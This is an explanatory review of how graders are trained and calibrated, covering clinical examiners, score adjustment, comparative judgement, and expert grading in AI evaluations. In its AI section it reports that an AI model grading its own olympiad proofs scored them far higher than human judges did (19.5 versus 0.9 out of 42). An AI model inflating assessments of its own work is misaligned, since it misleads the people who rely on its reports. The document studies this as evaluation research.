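Weitz's trained examiners gave lower marks than the untrained ones but were no closer to the expert panel's scores. This can happen when examiners are scattered on both sides of the right score. Suppose a performance deserves 20 marks and four examiners give it 18, 19, 21 and 22, an average error of 1.5 marks. After training, each gives one mark less: 17, 18, 20 and 21. The two lenient examiners are now closer to the right score, but the two harsh ones are further away, and the average error is still 1.5.

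Several other studies found that training made examiners stricter. Trained examiners passed fewer students in Pell's study and failed more in Preusche's. Neither result shows whether the extra failures were correct, because Pell didn't compare the marks with an agreed standard and Preusche compared trained examiners with untrained ones. Training may have helped examiners notice mistakes that the others missed, or it may have encouraged them to look for reasons to take marks off.

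If training makes examiners stricter, training only some of them is unfair. For example, if training lowers marks by half a point on a 12-point station, students on an OSCE circuit with only trained examiners will average half a point less per station than students who perform equally well on a parallel circuit with untrained examiners. A school that trains its examiners should therefore train all of them before the same exam, or at least mix trained and untrained examiners evenly across circuits.

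Thampy and colleagues conclude that the evidence for examiner training "remains limited and inconsistent." They warn that training could become a ritual that schools carry out because regulators expect it. They did not assess the quality of the studies, so their review can't show whether training is ineffective or has been poorly tested. They also report a study of nine dental examiners by Lin and colleagues inconsistently, describing a significant improvement in reliability in one place and no significant improvement in another.

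The largest trial tested only 35 minutes of training, so a better programme might still help. For now, the best reason to run a short session is the gain on borderline performances in Align, which suggests focusing the session on students close to the pass mark.

### A positive study of physiology examiners

*Impact of a Structured Faculty Development Program on Reducing Examiner Variability* (Bhattacharyya, Rawekar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results, though for written papers and not clinical stations. Thirty-two physiology teachers in India marked ten students' answers to one short essay question and ten multiple-choice questions. Half attended a six-hour workshop, then all 32 marked the same papers again. The trained group's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 48% to 88%, while the untrained group's rose from 53% to 55%. Agreement on the essay question rose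 from 0.79 to 0.91 in the trained group and fell from 0.83 to 0.75 in the untrained group.

The researchers didn't assign teachers to the training at random, so the trained group may have been keener to improve. A more serious problem is that the teachers had no answer key for the multiple-choice questions. They had to decide for themselves which answers were right, and the workshop taught them how to prepare a key. The trained teachers may therefore have become more accurate because they wrote better keys, and an exam board could get that benefit by handing out the correct answers.

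The trained group's average essay mark rose from 5.75 to 7.00 out of 10, which the researchers also count as an improvement. But they don't compare the marks with a consensus score, so the trained teachers may simply have become more lenient.

The statistics are also inconsistent. The researchers report F values of 1.22 and 1.03 with p values of 0.013 and 0.043, respectively, but F values that close to 1 would give p values of about 0.3, far from significant. For a separate test, they report a t value of 0.65 with a p value of 0.043, although a t value that small gives a p value above 0.5.

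The other four p values in the analysis of variance are what one would expect from eight sets of scores, not 32. In the table of first-round answers, the share of examiners who chose the intended answer to each question is also always a multiple of one eighth. The analysis may therefore have used only eight examiners' marks, or combined the marks in a way the researchers don't describe. Until they explain the numbers, the study is very weak evidence that training works.

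### More stations and more examiners

An exam can also reduce the effect of hawks and doves without changing how they mark, by having each candidate meet more examiners. At a single PLAB 2 station, examiners vary more than candidates. Across 18 stations with 18 different examiners, much of this variation cancels out, leaving examiner variance at about 8% of candidate variance.

Homer's figures can be used to estimate how reliable the exam would be at other lengths. The measure is dependability, the share of the variation in final scores that comes from real differences between candidates:

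$$\text{dependability} = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_d^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2 + \sigma_r^2}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of stations, and the variances are 0.685 for candidates (*c*), 0.030 for exam dates (*d*), 0.347 for stations (*s*), 0.958 for examiners (*e*) and 4.013 for everything unexplained (*r*). Dependability is 0.68 with 18 stations, and would be 0.52 with 9 and 0.79 with 36.

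Adding a second examiner to each of the 18 stations would require as many examiners as doubling the stations, and would give a dependability between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on how much of the unexplained variation comes from examiners. More stations are therefore at least as good a use of examiners' time, although they make the exam longer and need more rooms and actors.

McManus and colleagues give two reasons to keep examiners in pairs anyway. Examiners may take more care when a colleague is marking independently beside them, and without the second mark the study couldn't have measured examiners' severity. They suggest pairing a known hawk with a known dove, so that the marks balance without adjustment. This needs plenty of data on each examiner, and may be hard to arrange around hospital rotas.

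Some medical schools ask pairs to agree on one score instead. Faherty and colleagues had 12 doctors mark three videos alone and then in pairs. For an average performance, individual scores spanned 24 percentage points and the pairs' agreed scores spanned 12. Averaging each pair's individual scores would have reduced the range to 17, so discussion seems to have narrowed the range further. For a good performance, though, the agreed scores were more spread out than the averages. Extroverted doctors changed their scores less when they worked with a partner, perhaps because they dominated the discussion. These findings are tentative because the study had only six pairs.

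Extra stations help only if hawks and doves are spread randomly. If one hospital's examiners are harsher as a group, perhaps because they are used to stronger students, a student there will meet a harsh examiner at every station, however many there are.

### Adjusting scores with shared videos

An exam could instead estimate how harsh each examiner is and correct the scores, but this requires examiners whose marks can be compared. In PACES, examiners who travelled between centres made these comparisons possible, and McManus and colleagues needed about three sittings to link all the examiners.

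They also argue against telling hawks to be more lenient. If an examiner always gives half a mark too little, the exam's organizers can add it back, but if the examiner tries to compensate and sometimes overdoes it, they don't know how much to adjust. Essay graders receive the opposite advice. The argument makes sense only if the organizers actually adjust scores, since otherwise a hawk who isn't told to change will keep failing people.

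A newer method, Video-based Examiner Score Comparison and Adjustment (VESCA), creates links within a single sitting. The school films a few students at every station. Examiners score their live students as usual, then the films from their own station. Because examiners on every circuit score the same films, a Rasch model can estimate how harsh each group is and adjust all the students' scores.

*Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2021) compared eight groups of examiners in a 12-station OSCE taken by 113 medical students at Keele University in England. All the groups had received video-based training, so any differences between them remained despite it. For a student of average ability, the harshest group would have given 18.6 out of 27 and the most lenient 20.5, a gap of 1.3 standard deviations of student ability.

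Chance could explain part of that gap. The examiners in this exam had a standard deviation of about 1.4 marks. If the school had divided 96 such examiners into eight groups at random, the harshest and most lenient groups would be expected to differ by about 1.2 marks, even if no group shared a standard of its own. But students would still have been treated unequally, even if the gap arose by chance.

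With a pass mark of 59%, adjustment would have changed one student's result. At 69%, where many more students scored near the pass mark, it would have changed 18 results (15.9%).

Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023) used the method at two hospitals 37 miles apart in *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*. The hospitals barely differed on average, but the examiner groups differed by up to 6.9% of the scale. Adjusting the scores changed only one student's pass or fail result, but it moved 26.9% of the students by at least a tenth of the class in the rankings. Examiners scored only 47% of the videos they were asked to score, which makes the adjustments less certain. In the 2021 study, 90% of examiners took part when they scored the videos during the exam, and 63% did when they scored them online later. Scoring during the exam added 40 minutes to the session.

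These studies can't show whether the adjusted scores were closer to what students deserved, because nobody knows the students' true scores. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, instead simulated students whose true scores they had set. When the examiners at two schools were equally harsh on average, adjustment barely helped or made scores less accurate, because it passes the error in the estimate of each group's severity on to every student in the group. When the schools differed a lot, adjustment reduced the error in scores by up to 71% and improved accuracy for up to 93% of students.

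Those best results came from a difference of 20% of the scale, about three times the gap between the most extreme groups in the Keele exams. A real exam would probably gain much less. A school could first use VESCA to measure the differences, and adjust scores only if the differences are large. It should decide what counts as large before it sees the results, so that nobody can choose the threshold based on which students would pass.

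Adjustment may also change the pass mark. PLAB 2 uses borderline regression, which fits a line through candidates' scores and overall grades at each station and takes the score at the "borderline" grade as the pass mark. Examiners' errors make this line flatter, so the predicted score near the bottom of the scale is too high. After removing the modelled errors, Homer found that the pass mark fell by about three percentage points. Under a simplified version of the exam's rules, the pass rate rose from 87.2% to 97.1%. He doesn't expect the exam's method to change, because the higher pass mark gives patients more protection. But it also means some doctors may fail partly because their examiners disagreed.

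## Does calibration make graders right, or only alike?

Calibration trains graders to match a panel's consensus scores, which helps only if the panel is right. Critics argue that a panel can settle on a simplified reading of the work, and that training then teaches this reading to every grader. In that case, agreement rises, but graders who noticed something the panel missed learn to ignore it.

### What training to a consensus can lose

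The education researcher Pamela Moss made a well-known version of this objection in her 1994 article "Can there be validity without reliability?" Validity here means that the scores support the conclusions people draw from them. Moss argued that agreement between independent graders is only one way to justify a judgement, and that readers who know a student's situation could instead study the work together and debate what it shows, as a hiring committee might. Brian Huot, a scholar of writing assessment, complained that essay testers had paid much more attention to agreement than to validity.

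Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, partly accepts the point, saying that scores can be valid without high correlations between graders but not without credible evidence. For example, a teacher who never checks whether a student wrote an essay may reach the right conclusion about the student, but only by luck.

Suppose four essays each deserve a score halfway between the quality of their argument and that of their prose. Grader P scores only argument, and Grader Q scores only prose. The panel cares mostly about argument, so training teaches both graders to score argument.

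| Essay | Deserved score | P before training | Q before training | Average before training | Both graders after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Training raises exact agreement from 0% to 100%, but it also makes the average score, which was always right before, wrong on every essay. If only one grader reads each essay, training doesn't reduce accuracy, because P and Q were each already a point out on every essay. Dissent therefore helps most when a programme collects several judgements of the same work, or when the panel hears from Q in time to add prose to the rubric.

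Some medical educators go further and doubt that a single right score exists. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* argues that when senior doctors judge trainees at work, differences between their judgements hardly ever imply one "correct" perception, and that even contradictory judgements may be useful. One supervisor might notice that a trainee explained a diagnosis clearly, and another that she missed the patient's distress. A training director would want to know both, but averaging the two ratings would hide them.

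The studies of clinical examiners mostly ignored this possibility. Thampy and colleagues point out that many calibration programmes assume that a true score exists. They add that examiners who become stricter after training may have suppressed a legitimate professional judgement.

A panel's consensus may also depend on who is on it. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* describes earlier studies in which separate groups of reviewers discussed the same submission. Discussion increased agreement within each group but not between groups, where agreement often fell. A testing programme could check for this at range-finding by having two panels independently set scores for the same responses. If the panels disagree, graders shouldn't learn either panel's score as the correct one.

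### Why graders still need a shared standard

Without a shared standard, a candidate's result depends on who grades the work. *Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability* raises this as a fairness problem in clinical exams, where assessors approached the same task with different frames of reference. Meldrum (2025) adds in *Hawks, doves and ornithological aspirations* that nobody should be able to infer an examiner's sex, age or ethnicity from a candidate's score.

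Experts can differ widely when they score the same grant application. According to *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, several studies put the reliability of a single reviewer's score at about 0.2. By the standard formula for averaging independent scores, the average of three reviewers' scores would have a reliability of about 0.43, and it would take twelve reviewers to reach 0.75. Even if every reviewer had good reasons for their score, an application's result would depend heavily on which two or three of them scored it.

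*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, by contrast, found high agreement among reviewers of a European research grant programme. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason, presumably because the scores bunched near the top.

Programmes can keep a common standard and still learn from disagreement. The calibration meetings in *Teaching raters to see* focus on the cases with the largest disagreements and the reasons for them. Graders may have looked at different parts of the performance, used different criteria, or drawn the lines between score levels in different places. If a grader used a sensible criterion that the rubric leaves out, the panel may be able to improve the rubric by adding it.

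### Checking scores against outside evidence

One way to test whether graders are right is to check whether their scores predict something they had no part in. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) did this with 150 essays from an English Language GCSE. Seventeen examiners and the principal examiner had marked every essay. Benton and Gallacher compared the marks with the same students' English Language coursework and English Literature results.

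| Score for each essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with English Literature |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One examiner, adjusted | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two examiners | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of two examiners, adjusted | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Principal examiner | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Average of 17 examiners | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The adjustment subtracts each examiner's average mark and divides by the spread of that examiner's marks. This removes differences in severity, as training also tries to do. The adjusted marks predicted the outside results slightly better, so making examiners alike in this respect made the scores more informative, though adding a second examiner helped more.

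The average of 17 examiners also did better than the principal examiner, whose marks normally define the standard in English exams. The gap could be chance, since there were results for only about 125 students, but it gives some reason to take the consensus from several independent scores rather than from one senior person's.

This evidence is limited because the coursework and literature results come from the same period and from graders with similar backgrounds. If English teachers generally overrate polished prose, they will do so when grading coursework too, and the shared mistake will raise the correlations. Students' later performance in a course or a job would be a more independent check.

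Evidence that calibration makes graders right is much harder to find. The training experiments described earlier compared graders' scores with those of experts or other graders, not with how the people they graded did later. In medicine, *Guidelines* (Kogan, Hatala and colleagues, 2017) recommends training observers to share common standards and rates the support for this as moderate. It lists as unknown whether direct observation affects what trainees learn or how patients fare. A testing organisation could test whether calibration makes graders more accurate by having calibrated and uncalibrated graders score essays it already holds, then checking whose scores better predict the students' later grades.

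### Comparative judgement

Comparative judgement avoids training graders on a scale. Graders, called judges in this method, choose the better of two responses, and a statistical model turns many such choices into scores. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people compare things better than they rate them one at a time. A judge's severity doesn't affect the scores, because a harsh judge who would give two essays 3 and 2 and a lenient judge who would give them 5 and 4 both choose the same essay.

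The usual model is the Bradley–Terry model. If response *i* has quality θᵢ and response *j* has quality θⱼ, the probability that a judge prefers *i* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i-\theta_j}}{1+e^{\theta_i-\theta_j}}$$

Two equally good responses each win half the time, and a larger gap in quality makes the better one more likely to win. Suppose 15 judges each compare every pair of three responses, A, B and C.

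| Pair | Result | Odds | Gap in quality (natural log of the odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 10–5 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| B and C | B wins 10–5 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| A and C | A wins 12–3 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |

The model sets the average score to 0 by convention, so A gets 0.69, B gets 0 and C gets −0.69. These scores fit all three results exactly, because the gaps between A and B and between B and C add up to the gap between A and C. Real results rarely fit exactly, so software looks for the scores that make the results most probable.

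Even if nobody had compared A with C, the model would have given them the same scores, using B as the link. This saves a lot of work. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026), 15 examiners judged only 1,500 of the 11,175 possible pairs in a set of 150 essays.

Their examiners received the exam's assessment objectives but no detailed mark scheme, and were told that a gut reaction was fine. Walland and Benton tried two other methods on different essays from the same exam. In one, examiners ranked essays in packs of ten. In the other, "levels-only" marking, they chose a broad level for content and another for technical accuracy, but no mark within the level. The last column of the table shows the correlation with the student's mark for an essay in another paper of the same exam.

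| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner, full mark scheme | 1 | 149 | 0.50–0.73 (other studies) | 0.60–0.64 |
| Comparative judgement | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comparative judgement | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Comparative judgement | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Ranking packs of ten | 7.5 | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
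| Levels-only marking | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

With enough judgements, comparative judgement predicted performance on the other essay significantly better than ordinary marking, but it took almost four times as long. Levels-only marking by three examiners did nearly as well in about the same time as ordinary marking. These times exclude training and monitoring, which comparative judgement may reduce.

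Ranking had the highest reliability but barely improved on the 0.60 from ordinary marking of the same essays. The comparison between methods is rough because each used different essays and the reliability figures aren't on the same scale. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a method by its reliability alone.

Benton and Gallacher tested whether comparing essays side by side itself improves judgement. They took the comparisons from an earlier study and replaced each judge's choice with the essay that had the higher mark, using one of the 17 examiners' marks. The resulting scores correlated 0.56 with coursework and 0.65 with English Literature, compared with 0.57 and 0.61 for the real comparisons. The benefit of side-by-side comparison seems to come from having many judgements of each essay and combining them well. Ordinary marking could share that benefit if programmes paid more than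 one examiner to mark each essay.

The statistical model may matter less than the number of judgements. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* reanalysed published studies using raw scores instead of the model's scores, and found lower reliability and validity in only about a fifth of cases.

### The dispute over reliability

Studies of comparative judgement usually report scale separation reliability (SSR), the share of the variation in scores that doesn't come from measurement error:

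$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

Here *SD*² is the variance of the scores and *MSE* is the average of their squared standard errors. In the example with three responses, the variance is 0.48 and *MSE* is about 0.07, so SSR is about 0.85.

An early study, Whitehouse and Pollitt's *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (2012), reported a remarkably high reliability of 0.97 when 23 judges compared 564 geography essays. It used an adaptive version of the method, in which software chooses each new pair from the results so far and mostly matches essays that seem close in quality. This looks efficient, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one adds little information.

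Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce an SSR above 0.8 even from random data. This is probably because an essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then compared mainly with other early winners, so the gap that luck created between it and the early losers stays in the scores and looks like a real difference in quality.

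Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same problem with real judges and the GCSE essays that Benton and Gallacher later used. Adaptive pairing gave an SSR of 0.97. When judges compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays, the corrected SSR was 0.84 in the final published analysis. A separate study with random pairs gave 0.72. But scores from random pairs predicted students' other English results at least as well, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.61, compared with 0.51 and 0.58 for adaptive pairing. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes how the team behind the adaptive software later developed a fix.

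Researchers can avoid SSR by splitting the judges at random into two groups, fitting the model to each group's choices and correlating the two sets of scores. The correlation understates reliability because each set of scores uses only half the judgements. *Reliability*, a guide from the comparative judgement company No More Marking, calls SSR "contentious" and advises reporting the correlation between independent groups as well.

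In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 sets of comparisons and concluded that SSR is a reasonable stand-in for that correlation, provided researchers require an SSR of at least 0.8 rather than the customary 0.7. They found that ten comparisons per response were generally enough. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) recommends 41, based on simulations of how many are needed to estimate SSR accurately.

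### What comparisons leave undecided

The model uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the scores of A, B and C would leave every predicted result unchanged, so the comparisons can't show whether any of the three deserves a pass.

To set an absolute standard, a programme has to add responses whose scores it already knows. If A has a consensus score of 6 and C has a 4, B would get a 5, assuming the two scales line up evenly. But if the panel should have given A a 5, B should have had a 4.5. Exam boards have a similar problem when they use comparative judgement to carry a standard from one year's exam to the next. Williamson (2022), in *How are standard-maintaining activities based on Comparative Judgement affected by mismarking*, examines how errors in the original marks affect the result.

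The model also has no way to represent two defensible standards. If half the judges strongly prefer A for its argument and the other half strongly prefer B for its prose, the two responses get equal scores, just as they would if every judge had found them hard to separate. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* warns that SSR may overstate reliability when judges use different standards.

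Programmes can look for judges whose choices don't fit the model, but such a judge may be careless or may have noticed something the others missed. Walland and Benton removed one of their 15 judges from the comparisons and rankings because of poor fit. They say that in real marking, someone would have identified the judge earlier and offered support or stopped them from judging. A supervisor should ask why the judge made those choices before doing either.

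Judges may also share a bias. Benton and Gallacher cite a 1996 study of an English speaking test in which candidates' personalities, physical attractiveness and nationalities influenced the judges to some extent. Benton and Gallacher also checked whether comparative judgement of the GCSE essays favoured long ones, and found that it did so no more than the principal examiner's marks did.

If every judge overlooks a false claim in an essay, the essay will win comparisons as though the claim were true. Adding judges would only make its score look more certain. The mistake would also be harder to trace than in ordinary marking, where a reviewer can see which criterion earned the marks. According to *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* (2022), scores from comparisons give less information about how examiners reached their decisions.

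## How have AI evaluations prepared their expert graders?

Researchers often ask experts to judge AI-written proofs, reports and medical advice, but they tend to describe the experts' credentials in detail and say much less about how they trained or checked them. Credentials matter more in this work than in school testing, because someone who can't follow an olympiad proof can't grade it. But credentials don't show whether two qualified people apply the same standard, and in Palermo's data they made no difference to accuracy.

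Five published evaluations give enough detail to compare, and four of them use competition mathematics. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) had four judges score models' answers to the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). It came from MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on recent contests. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), an overlapping team had 13 judges mark more than 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduced IMO-Bench, which includes 1,000 proofs with expert scores. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in correct proofs and had two people score each one. Outside mathematics, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan,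 Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals in 44 occupations compare AI work with human work.

| | Petrov and colleagues | Dekoninck and colleagues | Luong and colleagues | Patwardhan and colleagues | Ospanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Not reported | None in the judges' guide | Not reported | Not reported | Not in main text |
| Practice | Trial run on three problems | Pilot of about 300 proofs, for four of the 13 judges | Not reported | Training for recruited experts | Not in main text |
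| Qualifying test | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Quiz for recruited experts | Not in main text |
| Hidden checks | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not in main text |
| Double grading | All answers | About 10% | Not reported | Three graders per piece of work | All proofs |
| Recalibration | Not reported | Coordinator reviewed disagreements and revised the instructions | Not reported | Not reported | Not in main text |
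| Agreement | Not reported | 90.4%, correct or incorrect | No figure | 70.8%, with partial credit for ties | 58% and 51% exact, on a scale from 0 to 7 |

Where a step is "not reported," the team may still have taken it. None of the five teams reports using validity responses. Three publish agreement figures instead.

The 2026 studies of AI-generated school explanations and voice agents each held calibration exercises with only five practice items. A grader who is right only 60% of the time has a 34% chance of getting at least four of the five right.

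### Preparing judges for AI-written proofs

The judges in *Proof or Bluff?* had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They read written instructions and then practised grading on three problems from the 2024 USAMO, which cleared up some small misunderstandings. The USAMO doesn't publish marking schemes, so the team wrote its own, using maths forum solutions that the judges had checked. Two judges independently scored the answers to each problem. Each judge read 132 answers, because 11 models each made four attempts at every problem.

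Petrov and colleagues had every answer scored twice, which is far more double scoring than NAEP does, but they report only average scores. They could use the scores they already have to calculate how closely the judges agreed. This would also help show which differences are meaningful in their test of automated graders. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own answers an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the judges gave them 0.9. Disagreement between judges could not plausibly explain that gap. But when o4-mini gave one model 12.0 and the judges gave it 12.6, the difference may be no bigger than the one between two judges.

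The judges scored five of the models, including the four with the highest scores, after the first round, when the answers were no longer fully anonymous. Leniency is unlikely to explain those four models' lead, because they scored between 8.0 and 12.6 points and no other model scored above 2.0. The team could still have checked for drift by mixing some earlier answers into the later batch.

Dekoninck and colleagues did more to prepare their judges. Four experienced judges started with a pilot, in which two judges graded about 35% of the proofs. The team used the judges' questions and disagreements to improve the instructions. The paper doesn't describe any practice for the other nine judges. During the main run, a coordinator reviewed disagreements and spoke to any judge who had many, much as a scoring leader would.

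INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, the guide for these judges, contains rules but no graded sample proofs. A proof passes if it skips a step "that follows without much reasoning or manual work." It fails if it calls a step trivial when the reason isn't immediately obvious. Two good mathematicians could disagree about which rule applies to a proof that handles one case and says the other is similar. Two annotated proofs, one that just passes and one that just fails, would help them more than another sentence of instructions.

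The guide settles how to grade skipped steps, a problem that troubled the IMO coordinators in 2025, who were used to judging what a student could have repaired. The researchers had told the models not to skip steps, so judges must assume that a model can't derive any step it wrongly calls trivial. This may be unfair to a model that could have filled the gap, but every judge can apply the rule in the same way.

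The pass mark is less clear. In one place, the guide sets it at 5 points out of 7. In the instructions for the grading form, "correct" seems to mean 6 or 7 points and "incorrect" 0 or 1, so a proof worth 5 is neither. Such proofs are probably rare, but they are the ones judges would look up the rule for.

Judges could mark a grade as uncertain or pass a proof to someone else if it was beyond their knowledge. They could also decline to grade a very long and tedious proof, which then went to nobody else. The collection therefore probably contains too few of the hardest proofs to grade, which would make the judges' agreement look better than it would be on everything the models wrote.

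After several hundred proofs, the team began showing judges a summary by o4-mini that listed possible errors. Judges said this made them faster and better at finding mistakes. To test for bias, the team compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

Both judges could still overlook an error because the list leaves it out. o4-mini also wrote 1,615 of the 5,062 proofs and, when the team tested it as a judge, was least accurate on its own work. A better test would be to show the summary to only one of the two judges on a random set of double-graded proofs.

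### What 90.4% agreement can show

Two judges graded about 500 of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Judges marked 43% of all the proofs as correct, so two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 51% of the time. Unweighted kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, would be about 0.80.

Dekoninck and colleagues use the figure to estimate how often one judge is wrong. If each judge is wrong on a proportion *p* of proofs, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

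$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

This gives an error rate of about 5%. But errors in reading proofs are unlikely to be independent, because a well-hidden flaw is hard for everyone to see. Suppose 5% of the proofs contain a flaw that every judge misses. The judges would agree on all of these proofs and be wrong. For overall agreement to be 90.4%, each judge would also have to be wrong on about 5% of the other proofs, so the true error rate would be about 10%.

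The team found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions can't fix. If judges rarely reject a valid proof but sometimes accept a flawed one, the mistakes are concentrated among the proofs labelled correct. For example, judges who never rejected a valid proof but each independently missed 8% of the flawed ones would also agree about 90% of the time, yet about one in eight of the proofs they accepted would be flawed. When the collection is used to measure how often models write correct proofs, that figure matters more than the 5%.

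The same uncertainty affects the claim that AI models judge proofs as well as people do. On a set of 292 proofs, the majority verdict from five GPT-5 attempts matched the human label 90.8% of the time, about as often as two judges matched each other. If a model found a flaw that the human judge had missed, this comparison would count the model as wrong.

Double grading also gave the team little evidence about individual judges. Each judge shared, on average, about 78 proofs with a colleague. A judge with a 5% error rate would disagree with colleagues on about 7 of these, and one with a 10% error rate on about 11, a difference that could easily be chance. The coordinator had better evidence than the number of disagreements, though, because rereading the proof usually shows who missed the error.

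### Expert scores without an agreement figure

Luong and colleagues gave their experts a marking scheme for each problem and four suggested ratings: correct (7 points), almost (6), partial (1) and incorrect (0). The experts could also give any other whole number of points up to 7. The researchers write that olympiad scores are "typically quite consistent across graders" but give no figure for consistency among their own graders.

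They need one because they use the experts' scores to check automated graders. Their automated grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. These averages, each over 30 problems, hide a lot of disagreement about single proofs. When models graded 1,000 individual proofs without a reference solution or marking scheme, the best model chose the same category as the expert only 54% of the time.

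Some of that gap may come from inconsistency in the experts' scores. The researchers calculate that even a perfect grader would have an average error of 3.9% of the scale, because four ratings can't reproduce every score from 0 to 7. That calculation treats each expert's score as exact. If a second expert scored 200 of the 1,000 proofs, the researchers could estimate the experts' agreement to within about six percentage points and see how much better a model could do.

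One of their examples shows why a second opinion would be useful. A model solved a geometry problem in an unexpected way, but its main lemma was false as stated because it left out a condition. The expert took off one point, giving the proof 6, since the lemma was easy to prove once the condition was added. The automated grader marked the whole solution wrong, which the researchers count as a failure of the software. They are probably right, but a strict olympiad marker might have taken off more than one point for a false lemma.

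### Proofs with planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues took solutions and marking schemes for the 2025 USAMO from MathArena, picked a target score at random, and inserted errors that should lower the proof to that score. Two annotators then independently graded the 48 resulting proofs. They gave the same score to 58% of the proofs, were within one point on 85%, and were at least three points apart on three proofs.

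The researchers call this strong consensus, which seems generous, though their proofs are harder to score consistently than most contest scripts. Random target scores fill the middle of the scale, where few real scripts fall. MathArena's scheme for the first problem also splits the 7 points into parts worth 1, 3, 2 and 1, the kind of scheme that Chen criticises at the IMO. Scoring each part separately gives markers more chances to differ.

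The reported statistics are also hard to reconcile. The annotators' scores correlated at 0.89 and had nearly the same average. If their scores were also equally spread out, QWK would be about 0.89, but the reported value is 0.76. Either one annotator used a much narrower range of scores, or the researchers calculated QWK in another way, perhaps separately for each problem. Only the narrower range would be a reason to retrain the annotator.

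The team then had a language model plant the errors and asked two experts to check a sample of 50 proofs. The experts gave the same score only 51% of the time but were never more than a point apart. However, about 17% of their scores differed from the intended score by two points or more. The language model may have planted a different error from the one intended, or the experts may have missed the error or judged it differently, and their close agreement with each other doesn't show which of these happened.

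Responses with planted errors could still make good validity responses. The location of each error is known, so a coordinator could check whether a judge found it without relying on another judge's opinion. Ospanov and colleagues use their proofs to test AI graders, but a team could also put a few of them in its human judges' queues.

### Comparing professional work

The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks needed at least four years' experience and had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Patwardhan and colleagues then found additional experts to grade the work, but they don't say whether these graders took the same training and quiz, or what the quiz covered. They also thank unnamed "vendor partners" without describing their role, so it is unclear whether a supplier tested the graders or gave them hidden check items.

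The team describes far more checking of the tasks than of the graders. Each task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. Researchers chose experts who consistently wrote good tasks, trained them as reviewers, and promoted the best to lead reviewers, who found and mentored others. AP chooses and uses its leaders in much the same way, but for grading rather than for writing questions.

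Graders saw a task, its source files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked with written reasons. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Ranking, like comparative judgement, removes differences in how severely graders mark, but the method depends on hiding who did the work, and the team admits that style may have given some models away. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A shared prejudice for or against AI work would make graders agree more often. Asking them after each comparison to guess which piece came from a model would show how often they could tell.

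The agreement figure gives full credit when two graders make the same choice, half credit when one picks a winner and the other calls a tie, and none when they pick opposite winners. By this measure, graders agreed 70.8% of the time. Agreement was highest for weaker models, which the team attributes to their work being easier to tell apart from a person's. Part of the pattern is due to chance agreement, which is higher when one side wins most comparisons. GPT-4o beat the human work in 12.5% of comparisons, and two graders who picked it at random that often would agree 78% of the time, ignoring ties. For GPT-5, which won 39%, they would agree 52% of the time.

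An agreement rate of 71% is low, but several graders together can still be accurate. If each grader independently picks the better piece of work 82% of the time, two graders will agree about 71% of the time, and a majority of three will be right about 92% of the time. The calculation fails if graders share a weakness. On average, a professional took nearly seven hours to do a task, and a grader took less than two hours to review it. If none of the three graders recalculates a spreadsheet, all three could prefer a neatly formatted one with a wrong total.

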